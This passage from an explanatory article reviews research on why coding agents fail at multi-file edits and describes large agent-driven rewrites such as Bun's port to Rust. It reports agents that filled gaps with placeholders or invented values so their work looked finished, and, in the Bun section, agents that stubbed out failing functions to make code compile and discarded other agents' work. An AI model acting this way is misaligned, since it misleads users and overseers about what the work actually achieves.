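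No fact dropped out of the window in either experiment. In practice, an agent can lose a fact it has already read when its scaffold compacts a long conversation, and a larger window could help by delaying the compaction. Mohammadi and colleagues expected such losses to matter, but their runs were too short to produce one.

### Stopping or guessing

When a fact is missing, the best response is often to say so. Mohammadi and colleagues deleted all eight numbers and recorded what each agent did.

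| Model and scaffold | Attempts | Said it was blocked | Created the missing file itself | Carried on in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 (25%) | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

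Agents that carried on usually left placeholders or made up values, so their work looked finished but was wrong. With so few attempts, the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. Still, 8 out of 8 implies a true rate of at least about 68%, and 0 out of 8 a rate of at most about 32%, so the difference between Opus and GPT-5 is too large to be chance. The scaffold may account for part of the difference, because GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 each ran in a different one. Haiku's rate was nearly the same, 13.5%, in a larger set of 96 attempts.

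An agent can only report a gap that it notices. Here the gap was noticeable because the instructions depended on files that didn't exist. In the shop, the agent would have no sign that a report elsewhere reads the checkout's messages, so even a model that always admits to missing information might carry on.

### Where the account falls short

Having the facts doesn't guarantee a correct edit, because the facts may contradict each other. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard and existing code that contradicted it, for example on whether to handle money as whole cents or decimal fractions. In all 39 attempts, the agents followed the written standard on every disputed point, even when it prescribed the worse practice.

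The researchers then varied the standard while existing code always showed the better practice. Agents chose that practice in 100% of decisions when the standard was correct, 33% when there was none and 0% when it was outdated. So if the shop's style guide still has a rule that prices are decimal dollars, deleting that rule would be safer than leaving it there. The formula misses this problem, since it would give a debt of zero to an agent that had read both the guide and the code.

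Nearly all of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, which is its biggest gap. For real repositories, nobody has a list of the facts that each edit needs, so Mohammadi and colleagues used a substitute. For each edit, they took the files that the edited file imports or that import it, and calculated the share that the agent had read shortly before. On 122 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, this score predicted success no better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, was about 0.49, where chance is 0.5. An earlier version of the score had reached 0.92, but only because it used information about the outcome.

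The null result may be due to the substitute rather than a flaw in the theory. Models probably remember much of these popular projects, so they can succeed without reading the neighbouring files. Imports are also a poor guide to coupling. On the artificial tasks, where the researchers knew the true dependencies, imports revealed only 40% of them. In the shop example, they would miss the link between the checkout and the report. The null result therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it leaves the theory without support from real code.

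### Supplying the right code

Other experiments on real code give a model the right code and vary what surrounds it. Sam-Bodden used 70 of the 71 multi-file tasks in SWE-bench Verified and supplied only the files that the developers had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a fix without running any tests. In one version, it received the whole files. In another, it received the code that needed editing in full and an outline of the rest, with the names of classes and functions but not their contents. In the last, it received only the code that needed editing.

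| What the model saw | Average tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 25,426 | 19 of 70 (27%) |
| Code to edit, with outlines of the rest | 8,629 | 23 of 70 (33%) |
| Code to edit only | 6,876 | 25 of 70 (36%) |

The outlines did no better than deletion, contrary to Sam-Bodden's preregistered prediction. The two-task difference is within the noise, since a rerun of the last version with identical settings solved 23 tasks and changed the outcome of six. Whole files scored lower, but this doesn't prove that extra code does harm, because the shorter versions also showed the model where to edit.

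The model still failed on 45 of the 70 tasks when all the code that needed editing was in a prompt of about 7,000 tokens. The code clearly fit in the context window, and none of it was far away in the prompt. Some of these failures may have happened because the model needed facts from files that the developers didn't change, which no version of the prompt included. Others may have happened because the model couldn't test its fix. Giving the mobile-app models the right files also helped little on multi-file tasks.

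Outlines may be unhelpful because they leave out details that an edit depends on. An outline of the shop's checkout might list the function `send_receipt` but not show whether it converts the price. Prose summaries have the same weakness. Sam-Bodden asked a model 45 questions about how code behaves, and it answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from a summary. Summaries by a leading model did no better than those by a small one. The summaries were about a seventh as long as the code, so longer ones might keep more detail. Still, the result suggests that an agent should reopen a file before editing it rather than rely on a summary of what it read earlier.

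### The right file or the right lines?

Search tools often pass a model short excerpts instead of whole files. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve excerpts for each task in SWE-bench Verified and no way to read anything else. When each excerpt had to come from a different file, the excerpts included the file that needed changing in 88% of tasks. When several could come from the same file, they included it in only 81%, but the model solved more tasks (46.8% against 39.2%).

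The extra excerpts seem to have helped because they covered more of the lines that needed editing. Among the tasks with one excerpt per file, the model solved 15% when the right file was absent, 37% when the file was there but no excerpt contained the lines to change, and 68% when the excerpts covered all those lines. Part of this rise probably reflects easier bugs, since a clear bug report makes the right lines easier to find and the fix easier to write.

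The advantage of several excerpts per file came mostly from single-file fixes, and it reversed when a plain keyword search chose the excerpts. It disappeared when an agent could open files itself, with success rates of 64.5% and 65.9%. Coding agents normally can open files, so they can still find the right lines despite a poor set of excerpts if they know which file to open.

The exact text also matters, because an edit has to match the code it replaces. *Skip the Compressor* tested this on 300 recent bugs by deleting a fifth of the tokens in every line that GPT-5.6 saw. The share of patches that the software could apply fell from 98% to 79%, and the share of bugs fixed fell by about ten percentage points. In more than a quarter of the tasks, searching for excerpts similar to the bug report found none of the files that needed changing. With no code, GPT-5.6 still fixed 9% of the bugs and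 Claude Opus 5 fixed 13%, perhaps partly from memory.

Agents that search for code themselves still miss much of the code they need. *ContextBench* compared the code that four models from 2025 gathered before writing a patch with the code that experts considered necessary. The models retrieved 59% to 72% of the necessary files but only 31% to 61% of the necessary lines. Between 18% and 44% of the code they retrieved went unused in the final patch, including some that the experts considered necessary, so finding the right code doesn't ensure that it will influence the edit.

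### How often is a missing fact to blame?

Of the three claims, the one about missing facts has the strongest evidence. It is the only one for which researchers have removed the supposed cause, put it back and seen the result change each time. This shows that a missing fact can make an agent fail, but it doesn't show that most failures happen this way.

Missing information explains some of the WideSWE failures but not others. When GPT-5.6-sol worked on one repository at a time, some of its new failures happened because it couldn't look up how the other repository worked. But the agent that sent Sentry's exception as a plain string had been asked for a structured value, and the agent that mishandled lists in Swagger had read the relevant code and judged it correct. Search tools and larger context windows wouldn't have given either agent any new information.

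Poor use of distant text could still contribute to such failures. An agent may make hundreds of calls between reading the request and writing the edit, and by then the important sentence is far back in the conversation. Mohammadi and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish the explanations. Researchers would rerun the agent several times from the moment just before an edit, with the necessary fact absent, present early in the conversation, present recently, or repeated just before the edit. If agents failed only when the fact was absent, they would need better search. If repeating a fact that was already there made them succeed, distance would be the problem. If they still failed when the fact was repeated just before the edit, the cause would have to be something other than context.

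## Do agents fail to see how the parts of a program depend on each other?

Agents do overlook dependencies, especially those not marked by an import or a shared word, and they succeed less often when researchers hide the links between files. But this explains only part of their failures, because agents often find the right code and then write the wrong change. In tests on ordinary bug fixes and new features, giving agents a map of the links has raised their success rate by at most about two percentage points when they could already search the code themselves.

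### Kinds of dependency

Some dependencies are explicit in the code, such as imports and function calls. Types can reveal others. For example, if a function declares that it takes a whole number, a type checker can flag callers that still pass it text. A class can also inherit from another, so a change to the parent class affects its children.

Other dependencies exist only by agreement, such as the format of messages between the shop's checkout and its monthly report. A configuration file may hold a value that code elsewhere looks up by name. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a time limit in a configuration file that affects a pool of database connections, a load balancer and a safety cut-off, each in a different module. Some rules appear only in a style guide, or in a test that expects a particular result.

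Suppose the shop that is moving its prices to cents also offers vouchers and free delivery on orders over $50. The checkout calls a function that subtracts 5 from an `amount`, and a settings file contains the line `free_delivery_over: 50`. If neither changes, a $5 voucher will take off five cents, and every order over 50 cents will ship free.

An agent can look for affected places with a text search tool such as grep. It searches for "price", gets every line containing the word, and opens the files that look relevant. The voucher code and the free-delivery limit don't contain the word, so the search doesn't return them.

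The agent could instead follow a dependency graph, in which each file or function is a point and each import or call is a line between two points. It would start at the database model, move to the files that import the model, and then to the functions those files call, including the voucher function. Nothing in the graph connects these to the monthly report.

| Place to update | How it depends on the price | Search for "price" | Graph of imports and calls |
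|---|---|---|---|
| Web interface | Imports the database model | Found | Found in one step |
| Checkout | Imports the database model | Found | Found in one step |
| Tests | Import the model and expect 19.99 | Found | Found in one step |
| Voucher code | Receives an amount from the checkout | Missed | Found in two steps |
| Monthly report | Reads messages with a "price" label | Found, among many other lines | Missed |
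| Free-delivery limit | The checkout compares it with the order total | Missed | Missed |
| Style guide | Contains a rule that prices are in dollars | Found | Missed |

Even together, the two methods would miss the free-delivery limit. But the agent has to open the checkout code anyway, and there it could notice that the code compares the total with a setting. An agent that reads code well can therefore follow links that neither method finds.

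### How many places do agents find?

Code editors use a program called a language server to find where a function is used. The server indexes the code, and *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) explains that it returns only valid references rather than every matching line. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call site of five functions in Requests, a Python library. Of the places it listed, 76% were real call sites when it used text search, compared with 100% when it used a language server.

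Either way, the agent found only about two thirds of the real call sites. The answer key came from the same language server that the agent could query, so the call sites it missed were available to it. Xu attributes the omissions to a lack of thoroughness rather than to the tool.

Agents that used text search to rename something across several files completed every rename, while agents with a basic language server missed a call site in three quarters of them. A version of the server that also displayed each matching line closed most of the gap. Some of the gap remained because a language server leaves out comments and quoted text, such as the "price" label in the shop's messages, which a rename also has to change. Xu's study is preliminary and covers only a few repositories, but it shows why a more precise tool can still lead to a less complete change.

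Agents can miss dependencies even in a program small enough to read in full. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a blogging program of 40 files and about 3,500 lines. The table shows the average share of the necessary files that the agent opened or edited.

| Help given to the agent | Files share words with the request | Files linked by chains of imports | Hidden dependencies |
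|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond its usual search tools | 90.0% | 79.7% | 76.2% |
| A list of files ranked by keywords | 100% | 85.1% | 78.2% |
| A dependency graph tool | 88.9% | 76.4% | 99.4% |

In one hidden-dependency task, the agent had to add a logger to a base class. Another file creates objects of that class and has to supply the logger, but that file shares no words with the request. The graph tool returned it in a single call.

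Paipuru defined hidden dependencies as those that only a graph would reveal, which makes the near-perfect score less impressive. The score also counts files the agent opened, whether or not it edited them correctly. The middle column doesn't show how useful the graph is, because the agent ignored the tool in all 30 of those runs despite an instruction to use it. It used the tool in all 31 runs with hidden dependencies, after Paipuru had improved the prompt.

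### RepoMirage: hiding the links

A stricter test keeps the task the same but makes the dependencies harder to see. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SWE-bench Verified. Agents often need to see very little of the repository to solve that benchmark's tasks, and GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of those it solved.

The researchers changed each repository in three ways without altering what the program does:

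- They replaced direct imports with chains of four intermediate files, so the import line no longer shows where the code comes from.
- They renamed the file that needs fixing, put a wrapper in its old place and added similar-looking decoys that the program never runs.
- They moved constant values out of the code into separate data files.

Existing tests still passed in the altered repositories, and the developers' fix still worked. Eight models attempted the original issues in these repositories. Average success fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the number of files the agents opened rose from about 5 to 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and the much older GPT-4.1 from 38.4% to 18.2%.

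The researchers also report a larger fall, from 66.8% to 25.3%, but the two figures come from different tasks. For the second, they kept the multi-file issues and turned the rest into three kinds of puzzle about the altered repositories.

| Task | Original repositories | Altered repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | 66.8% | 49.8% |
| Multi-file issues only | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| Restore a missing link in an import chain | – | 17.2% |
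| Identify the file that the program really runs | – | 28.3% |
| Match deleted names to their values | – | 33.9% |
| Multi-file issues and the three puzzles together | – | 25.3% |

The fall to 25.3% therefore doesn't mean that agents lost more than half of their ability to fix issues. The figures for multi-file issues are a fairer comparison, and success there fell by about half, to 51% of its original level. These averages imply that success on single-file issues fell less, from about 72% to 55%, which is 76% of its original level.

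Compounding could explain this difference. If hiding the links cuts an agent's chance of success to 76% of its former level for each file it must change, two files would leave 58% and three would leave 44%. The multi-file issues average between two and three files, so the actual 51% is about what we would expect if hiding the links made each file harder to change but added no difficulty in coordinating the changes.

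### Missing ability or harder task?

Both are probably involved. The altered repositories are harder to work in, but they are also stranger than most real code, since few developers would route a standard library through four files or surround a module with decoys. No human scores are reported, so it is unclear how much experienced programmers would slow down or how often they would fail.

In another test, agents received a hint that explained the three kinds of alteration in general terms, without naming the files to edit or the missing values. With the hint, GPT-5's success rate at restoring import chains rose from 11% to 82%, and its scores on the other two puzzles rose from about 36% to 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on those two puzzles rose from about 60% to 85%.

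GPT-5 could evidently trace a four-file chain once it had information that such chains existed, but it usually failed to work out the unfamiliar structure on its own. This is a narrower weakness in understanding dependencies than being unable to follow them. It may matter less in ordinary code, which follows conventions that appear many times in the model's training data.

The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In the altered repositories, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 spent more of each attempt exploring and were less likely to go from reading a file to editing one. When one agent summarised the relevant structure and a second agent used the summary to solve the task, success rose for all four models tested, on every type of task. The extra agent also added a second round of work, so the benefit may not come entirely from the summary.

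### Change impact analysis and CodePlan

Programmers had a method for tracing dependencies long before coding agents. Change impact analysis starts from a proposed edit and finds everything it could affect. *CodePlan* (2023) turned this into an algorithm that directs a language model:

1. The model makes an edit.
2. The software updates its dependency graph and works out which other places the edit may affect.
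3. It adds those places to a queue.
4. The model takes the next place in the queue and makes any edit it needs.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

In the shop, the owner's request starts the process at the database model. The software adds the web interface, the checkout and the tests to the queue. When the language model edits the checkout, an analysis that follows values into the functions they reach would add the code that handles vouchers. The queue then empties and the process stops, but the monthly report is still in the old format.

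The algorithm keeps track of which places may need edits, so none are lost if they drop out of the model's context. But the analysis that finds these places can miss some or flag too many. If it checks only whether a function's name or inputs have changed, it may miss that a value called "price" is now in cents. If it flags everything that could be affected, the model has to examine many places that need no edit.

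*CodePlan* used GPT-4 to move C# projects to new packages and to carry edits through Python projects. It got five of six repositories to pass validity checks, such as building without errors. The comparison systems used error messages from a build tool or type checker to find the next edit, and none of their repositories passed. Six repositories are a small sample, and a program can build without errors and still produce wrong results. The result shows that an explicit queue of edits helped a 2023 model, which was far less able to search and to check its own work than current agents are.

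### Do graphs help agents that can already search?

Later tools let the model itself query the graph instead of following a fixed queue. Early examples are RepoGraph (2024) and LocAgent (2025). LocAgent's graph records which file or class contains a piece of code, what it imports, what it calls and what it inherits from. CodeGraph, a tool described in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), has one command that lists everything that depends on a given piece of code and another that lists the tests covering a file. An agent can now do one round of change impact analysis with a single command.

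Agents don't normally move through code along these links. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that the files an agent touches form a connected region of the graph, but that its consecutive steps are no closer together than chance. Fewer than half of the items the agents touched could be matched to the graph, so the result covers only part of what they did. Still, it suggests that agents can reach related code without following the graph link by link.

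Replacing text search with a graph can make a strong agent worse. Lin and colleagues compared LocAgent, which uses a graph, with OpenAI's Codex, which uses text search, giving both the same model. Codex's first five guesses included every function that needed changing for 83.2% of the 274 bugs, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. But every fix involved a single file, so the comparison doesn't test whether a graph helps to find edits spread across several files.

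Adding graph information to text search helped slightly. Lin and colleagues inserted comments above each function listing what calls it and what it calls. Codex's score rose from 83.2% to 85.4% on those bugs, and from 61.9% to 63.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then had a model write fixes for the 80 Verified tasks where the comments had changed Codex's guesses. It solved 48 with the new guesses and 38 with the old ones. Those 10 extra tasks would add about two percentage points across all 500. *LARGER* (2026) proposes a similar combination, in which the agent searches by keyword and also receives each match's graph neighbours.

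*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test on larger changes. The researchers gave Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, five kinds of map and tested each on the same 253 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Map available to the agent | Tasks solved | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | – |
| Definitions and what contains them | 50.6% | −21% |
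| Function calls | 46.2% | −26% |
| Imports between files | 49.4% | −23% |
| Documentation search | 44.3% | −19% |
| All of these combined | 50.6% | −17% |

The maps saved tokens because the agent read fewer files, but they hardly changed how many tasks it solved. Across the five maps, the agent failed 124 times on tasks it had solved without a map. In 100 of these cases, it edited the right files but got the fix wrong. On 166 security fixes, the map of function calls raised success from 28.9% to 34.3%, a difference of only nine tasks.

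The maps helped more when the agent only had to find a fault. For bug reports about the Linux kernel, the agent's first ten guesses included the faulty file 71.7% of the time without a map and 82.9% of the time with the combined map. In one case, the kernel froze while copying files to a network drive, and the fault was two layers down, in code for sending requests between computers. The map of function calls led the agent to that code, while the agent without a map took 42 actions and still missed the fault.

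In another case, a Wi-Fi card stopped working when the computer went to sleep. The call map led the agent away from the faulty driver, because the driver loads its software without a direct call. An ordinary keyword search ranked the driver first. A graph helps most when it contains the kind of link the problem depends on, but the agent may not know which kind that is until it understands the problem.

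### RAIM: a graph plus several designs

RAIM, a system for adding features, shows a much larger gain on multi-file changes. *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 114 tasks, 53 of which changed several files. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, RAIM solved 18.9% of the multi-file tasks, compared with 3.8% for Agentless, the fixed procedure used in the mobile-app tests.

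RAIM differs from Agentless in three main ways. It uses a graph to find related files and then searches outward for functions, one neighbour at a time. It prompts the model for five different designs and writes a patch for each. It then examines what each patch may affect, runs the related tests and has the model choose the best patch.

In one task, the developers of the code checker Pylint wanted an option controlling whether its diagrams include Python's standard library. Agentless's patch removed the library's classes while Pylint was reading the code, which also destroyed information about classes that inherit from them. RAIM's patch removed them later, when Pylint draws the diagram, and added the new option in a second file.

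| System and model | Single-file tasks solved | Multi-file tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% | 3.8% |
| RAIM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 18.9% |
| Agentless, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| RAIM, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.2% | 17.0% |

With Gemini, RAIM raised the number of multi-file tasks solved from two to ten. Single-file success nearly tripled as well, so much of RAIM's benefit with this model isn't specific to multi-file changes. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the number of multi-file tasks solved rose from four to nine, while single-file success barely changed. That fits the dependency explanation better, but the numbers are too small to settle it.

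Liu and colleagues also tested RAIM on DeepSeek-V3.2 with one part removed at a time. The full system solved 34.2% of all tasks. It solved 29.8% without the graph search for functions, 22.8% without patch evaluation and 21.1% with one design instead of five. Writing several designs and evaluating the patches each mattered more than the graph search. But the graph also supplied information to the design and evaluation stages, so this comparison may understate how much dependency information helped.

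### Do repository guide files help?

Many developers give agents a guide to a repository, often in a file called AGENTS.md. It may describe the main folders, explain how to run tests and list coding rules. If agents mainly lacked an overview of how the program fits together, such a file should help them find the right code sooner.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found no sign that a written guide to a project helps agents find relevant files sooner. They ran four combinations of model and scaffold on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Agents took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file with a guide as without one, and one model took more. Guides written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and guides written by models lowered it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant.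 The model-written guides raised costs by more than 20%.

The agents did read and follow the guides. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a guide mentioned it and almost never otherwise. So a guide can help by stating a rule that an agent wouldn't guess, even if an overview of the folders adds little that the agent couldn't quickly find.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Guide files made no measurable difference to success on 17 tasks from three repositories. Khatri examined attempts that failed only a few tests and attributed the failures to programming skill rather than missing knowledge of the repository. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that tried again after a request had failed. The study is so small that it would often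 miss even a 30-point effect.

Neither study rules out a benefit for large multi-file changes. Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks from lesser-known projects changed only 2.5 files on average, and an agent that finds the first relevant file quickly may still miss others. The guides were also general. A line in the shop's guide saying that the monthly report reads the checkout's "price" messages would supply the link that the dependency graph lacks. Khatri leaves open whether guides written for a particular task would help.

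### How much could a perfect map fix?

The WideSWE results allow a rough estimate of how much a perfect map of dependencies would help. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex solved 51 of the 120 tasks and failed 26 after missing a place that had to change. With a perfect map, it might have edited every repository in those 26 tasks. If it had then solved them at the same 55% rate as other tasks in which it edited every repository, it would have solved about 14 more, raising its success rate from 42.5% to about 54%.

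That would be a large improvement, but the agent would still fail almost half the tasks. The estimate leaves out places the agent missed in repositories it edited, so a perfect map might help more. But some of the 26 failures came from misjudging code the agent had already read, which a map wouldn't prevent. Real maps also leave out many dependencies that exist only by agreement.

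## What lets agents complete very large changes?

Agents completed some very large rewrites in 2026 because the old program defined the right result, automatic checks kept exposing remaining errors, and a large budget let the agents keep fixing them. An expert also designed the process and corrected it along the way. Each agent worked on a small piece at a time, which made the size of the rewrite less of an obstacle.

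Agents have completed some very large rewrites, which seems to contradict the benchmark results. On WideSWE, agents often failed to carry a change of about a dozen files into a second repository. Yet in May 2026, agents translated all 535,496 lines of the program Bun into another programming language in 11 days. By September, GitHub had used agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code.

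Part of the contradiction comes from how people count success. Bun's new version is known to have broken 19 things that used to work. Its developers fixed them all, and most people would call the port a success. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the port would have failed if a hidden test had covered any one of the 19.

### Translating Bun

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs, installs packages, and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release it too early or twice, the program can crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes them, so Sumner decided to try a port, a version of Bun written in Rust.

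*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the account, but outsiders can check much of it against the project's commits.

The most important decision was to translate the program rather than redesign it. The Rust version keeps the same architecture, and each Zig file has a Rust counterpart. This settled many of the choices that agents would otherwise have had to coordinate. If agents translated the shop's checkout this way, they would copy the old checkout's use of dollars or cents in its messages instead of having to choose between them.

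Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Rust requires programmers to make explicit how long memory has to last, so agents then read every field of every data structure in the program to work this out, and recorded the answers in a second shared file. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

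For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have kept using that memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

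At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the repository. None of the code worked after the first pass, so the agents moved through a series of stages that each exposed the remaining errors in a different way.

| Stage | What exposed the errors | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Translate each file | Two reviewing agents | 1,448 files |
| Make the code compile | The Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors |
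| Make each of Bun's commands run | Crash reports | One list per command |
| Pass the tests | Bun's test suite | 972 failing test files at first, 23 two days later, then none |

The test suite was unusually thorough, with about 60,000 tests that made more than a million checks on some systems. It was also written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions.

The hardest compiler errors arose where Sumner departed from the original design. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 smaller units so that the Rust code would compile faster. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between units, so copying the old file wasn't enough. One set of agents worked out and recorded where the code causing these dependencies should go, and another set moved it. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commits, counts 96 units, which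 the agents got to compile one at a time.

### What went wrong at Bun

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. Agents sharing a copy of the repository used Git commands that set aside or discarded unfinished work, including one another's. Sumner stopped the run and banned those commands.

Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Some tests wrote gigabytes to disk or started thousands of processes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times.

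When the agents made mistakes, Sumner usually changed their instructions and let them redo the work instead of correcting the code by hand. This requires someone to judge which mistakes will recur and to read enough of the output to notice bad patterns early. Sumner spent most of the 11 days doing that reading.

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One example involved assertions, which are lines that stop a program if an expected condition is false. Bun's Zig assertions ran in every version of the program, but the agents replaced some with a Rust form that the compiler leaves out of the version users receive, along with any code inside it. One of these assertions contained a call that registered a file for live updates, so in some projects live updates broke for users but still worked in developers' test versions.

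Another regression came from unfinished work. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and an agent had set the block size to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and noted in a comment that a later stage would supply the real value. No agent replaced the 64, so the limit fell from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

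The other errors Sumner describes are smaller. Bun crashed on some text with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte. It also displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr", because the Rust code looked for colour markers after inserting the name instead of before.

These errors have to be weighed against the 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port had fixed by July 8. The new version was still available only as a preview then, although Claude Code had been running on it since June 17. It had gone through eleven rounds of automated security review after the merge, and continuous testing with random input had led to about 15 more pull requests.

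The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The agents produced 690 million tokens of output and added about a million lines to the repository. At ten tokens per line, those lines come to about 10 million tokens, so the agents wrote roughly 70 tokens for every token of code that Sumner merged. Most of the output presumably went into reasoning, reviews and code that other agents later replaced. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year to do the job.

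### Replacing GitHub's software in pieces

GitHub's Copilot runtime is the scaffold behind its coding agent. It manages sessions, runs tools and calls models for several products, including GitHub's command-line agent and the code editor VS Code. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes leading its move from TypeScript to Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in tokens.

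Sumner had replaced the whole program at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub ported its Copilot runtime gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the new Rust code ran alongside the remaining TypeScript through an interface called N-API, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions during the port. Both approaches worked, so neither is essential to completing a very large change.

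Downie (2026) recounts in *Making the migration affordable* that the new code arrived in 128 pull requests. They averaged at least 6,000 lines each, about 15 times the size of the median WideSWE change. GitHub's existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole product, ran against the replacement code throughout. A mistake in one piece could therefore show up while most of the program was still in its old, working form.

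Toub also divided the work within a piece. Fifteen agent sessions worked at once on the code that manages sessions, each with its own copy of the files and its own branch (a separate line of commits). This arrangement prevents the kind of collision that halted Bun's first run. Sumner couldn't give every agent its own copy because Bun's repository was too large for the disk.

GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the code and built the connections to other products. Toub estimates that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In GitHub's tests, the new runtime was three to six times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program.

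The two ports had similar AI costs per line. GitHub paid about 15 cents per line of new Rust, and Bun's port cost about 21 cents per line for the 780,000 lines of Rust it had by July. These figures leave out the engineers' time and the cost of the old tests, which both companies had built over years of ordinary development.

### What the rewrites had in common

Both projects had several advantages that an agent working on a benchmark task lacks.

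| | Bun | Copilot runtime | WideSWE task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines correct behaviour | The Zig version | The TypeScript version | A written request |
| Tests of the required behaviour | The agents could run them | The agents could run them | Hidden from the agent |
| How the work divides | By file, compilation unit and test | 128 pull requests | Two or three repositories |
| AI budget | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | One attempt, averaging 87 model calls for the best agent |
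| Who corrects the process | Bun's creator | Toub and teammates | Nobody |

The pieces were also small. Bun's Zig files averaged about 370 lines, a little less than the 416 lines of the median WideSWE change. An agent translating a file could work from the original, the porting guide and the record of memory lifetimes. Much of the port was in effect a repeated edit, like F Prime's move to a new file of definitions, though each repetition took more skill.

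Two other migrations followed a similar method. Anthropic reports that Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Hundreds of agents worked through eight stages, each ending with a check, and then compared the new program's behaviour with the old one's. Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes a rewrite of about half a million lines in which the old system's behaviour, including its bugs, was the only standard for correctness.

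Copying a program's bugs on purpose makes the new version much simpler to check. A tester can send the same input to both programs and treat any difference as an error, without deciding which answer is better. New features can't be checked this way. When an agent changed Sentry's exception into a plain string, there was no older version with a structured exception to expose the mistake.

Agents can also build a large program without an original to copy. A developer at Microsoft first had agents build all the parts of a word processor at once. They wrote 150,000 lines, but the project became too complex before any of it was usable. The developer eventually succeeded by having an agent read a record of the project's progress, choose the next item, build it, test it and commit it. Over 39 days, 565 sessions produced about 350,000 lines, or roughly 620 lines per session. This suggests that working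 in small steps and testing each one matters even when there is nothing to translate.

It would help to know how much agents benefit from having the old code, beyond seeing how the old program behaves. ProgramBench, a 2026 benchmark described by Wang and colleagues, requires agents to rebuild whole programs from a runnable copy and its documentation. The agent can see what the program does but has to design the code itself. If the same agents also translated those programs from source, the difference in success would show how much the old design helps.

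Nobody has repeated one of the large ports with a single advantage removed, so it's unclear which advantage mattered most. A stronger model may also explain part of the contrast with WideSWE, since Claude Fable 5 wasn't among the models tested there. Companies rarely publish accounts of abandoned rewrites, so nobody knows how many have failed. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists rewrites at five companies, but some are still under way. GitHub and Anthropic also sell the agents they used. The cases show that such rewrites are possible, but not how often they succeed.

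### When does splitting the work help?

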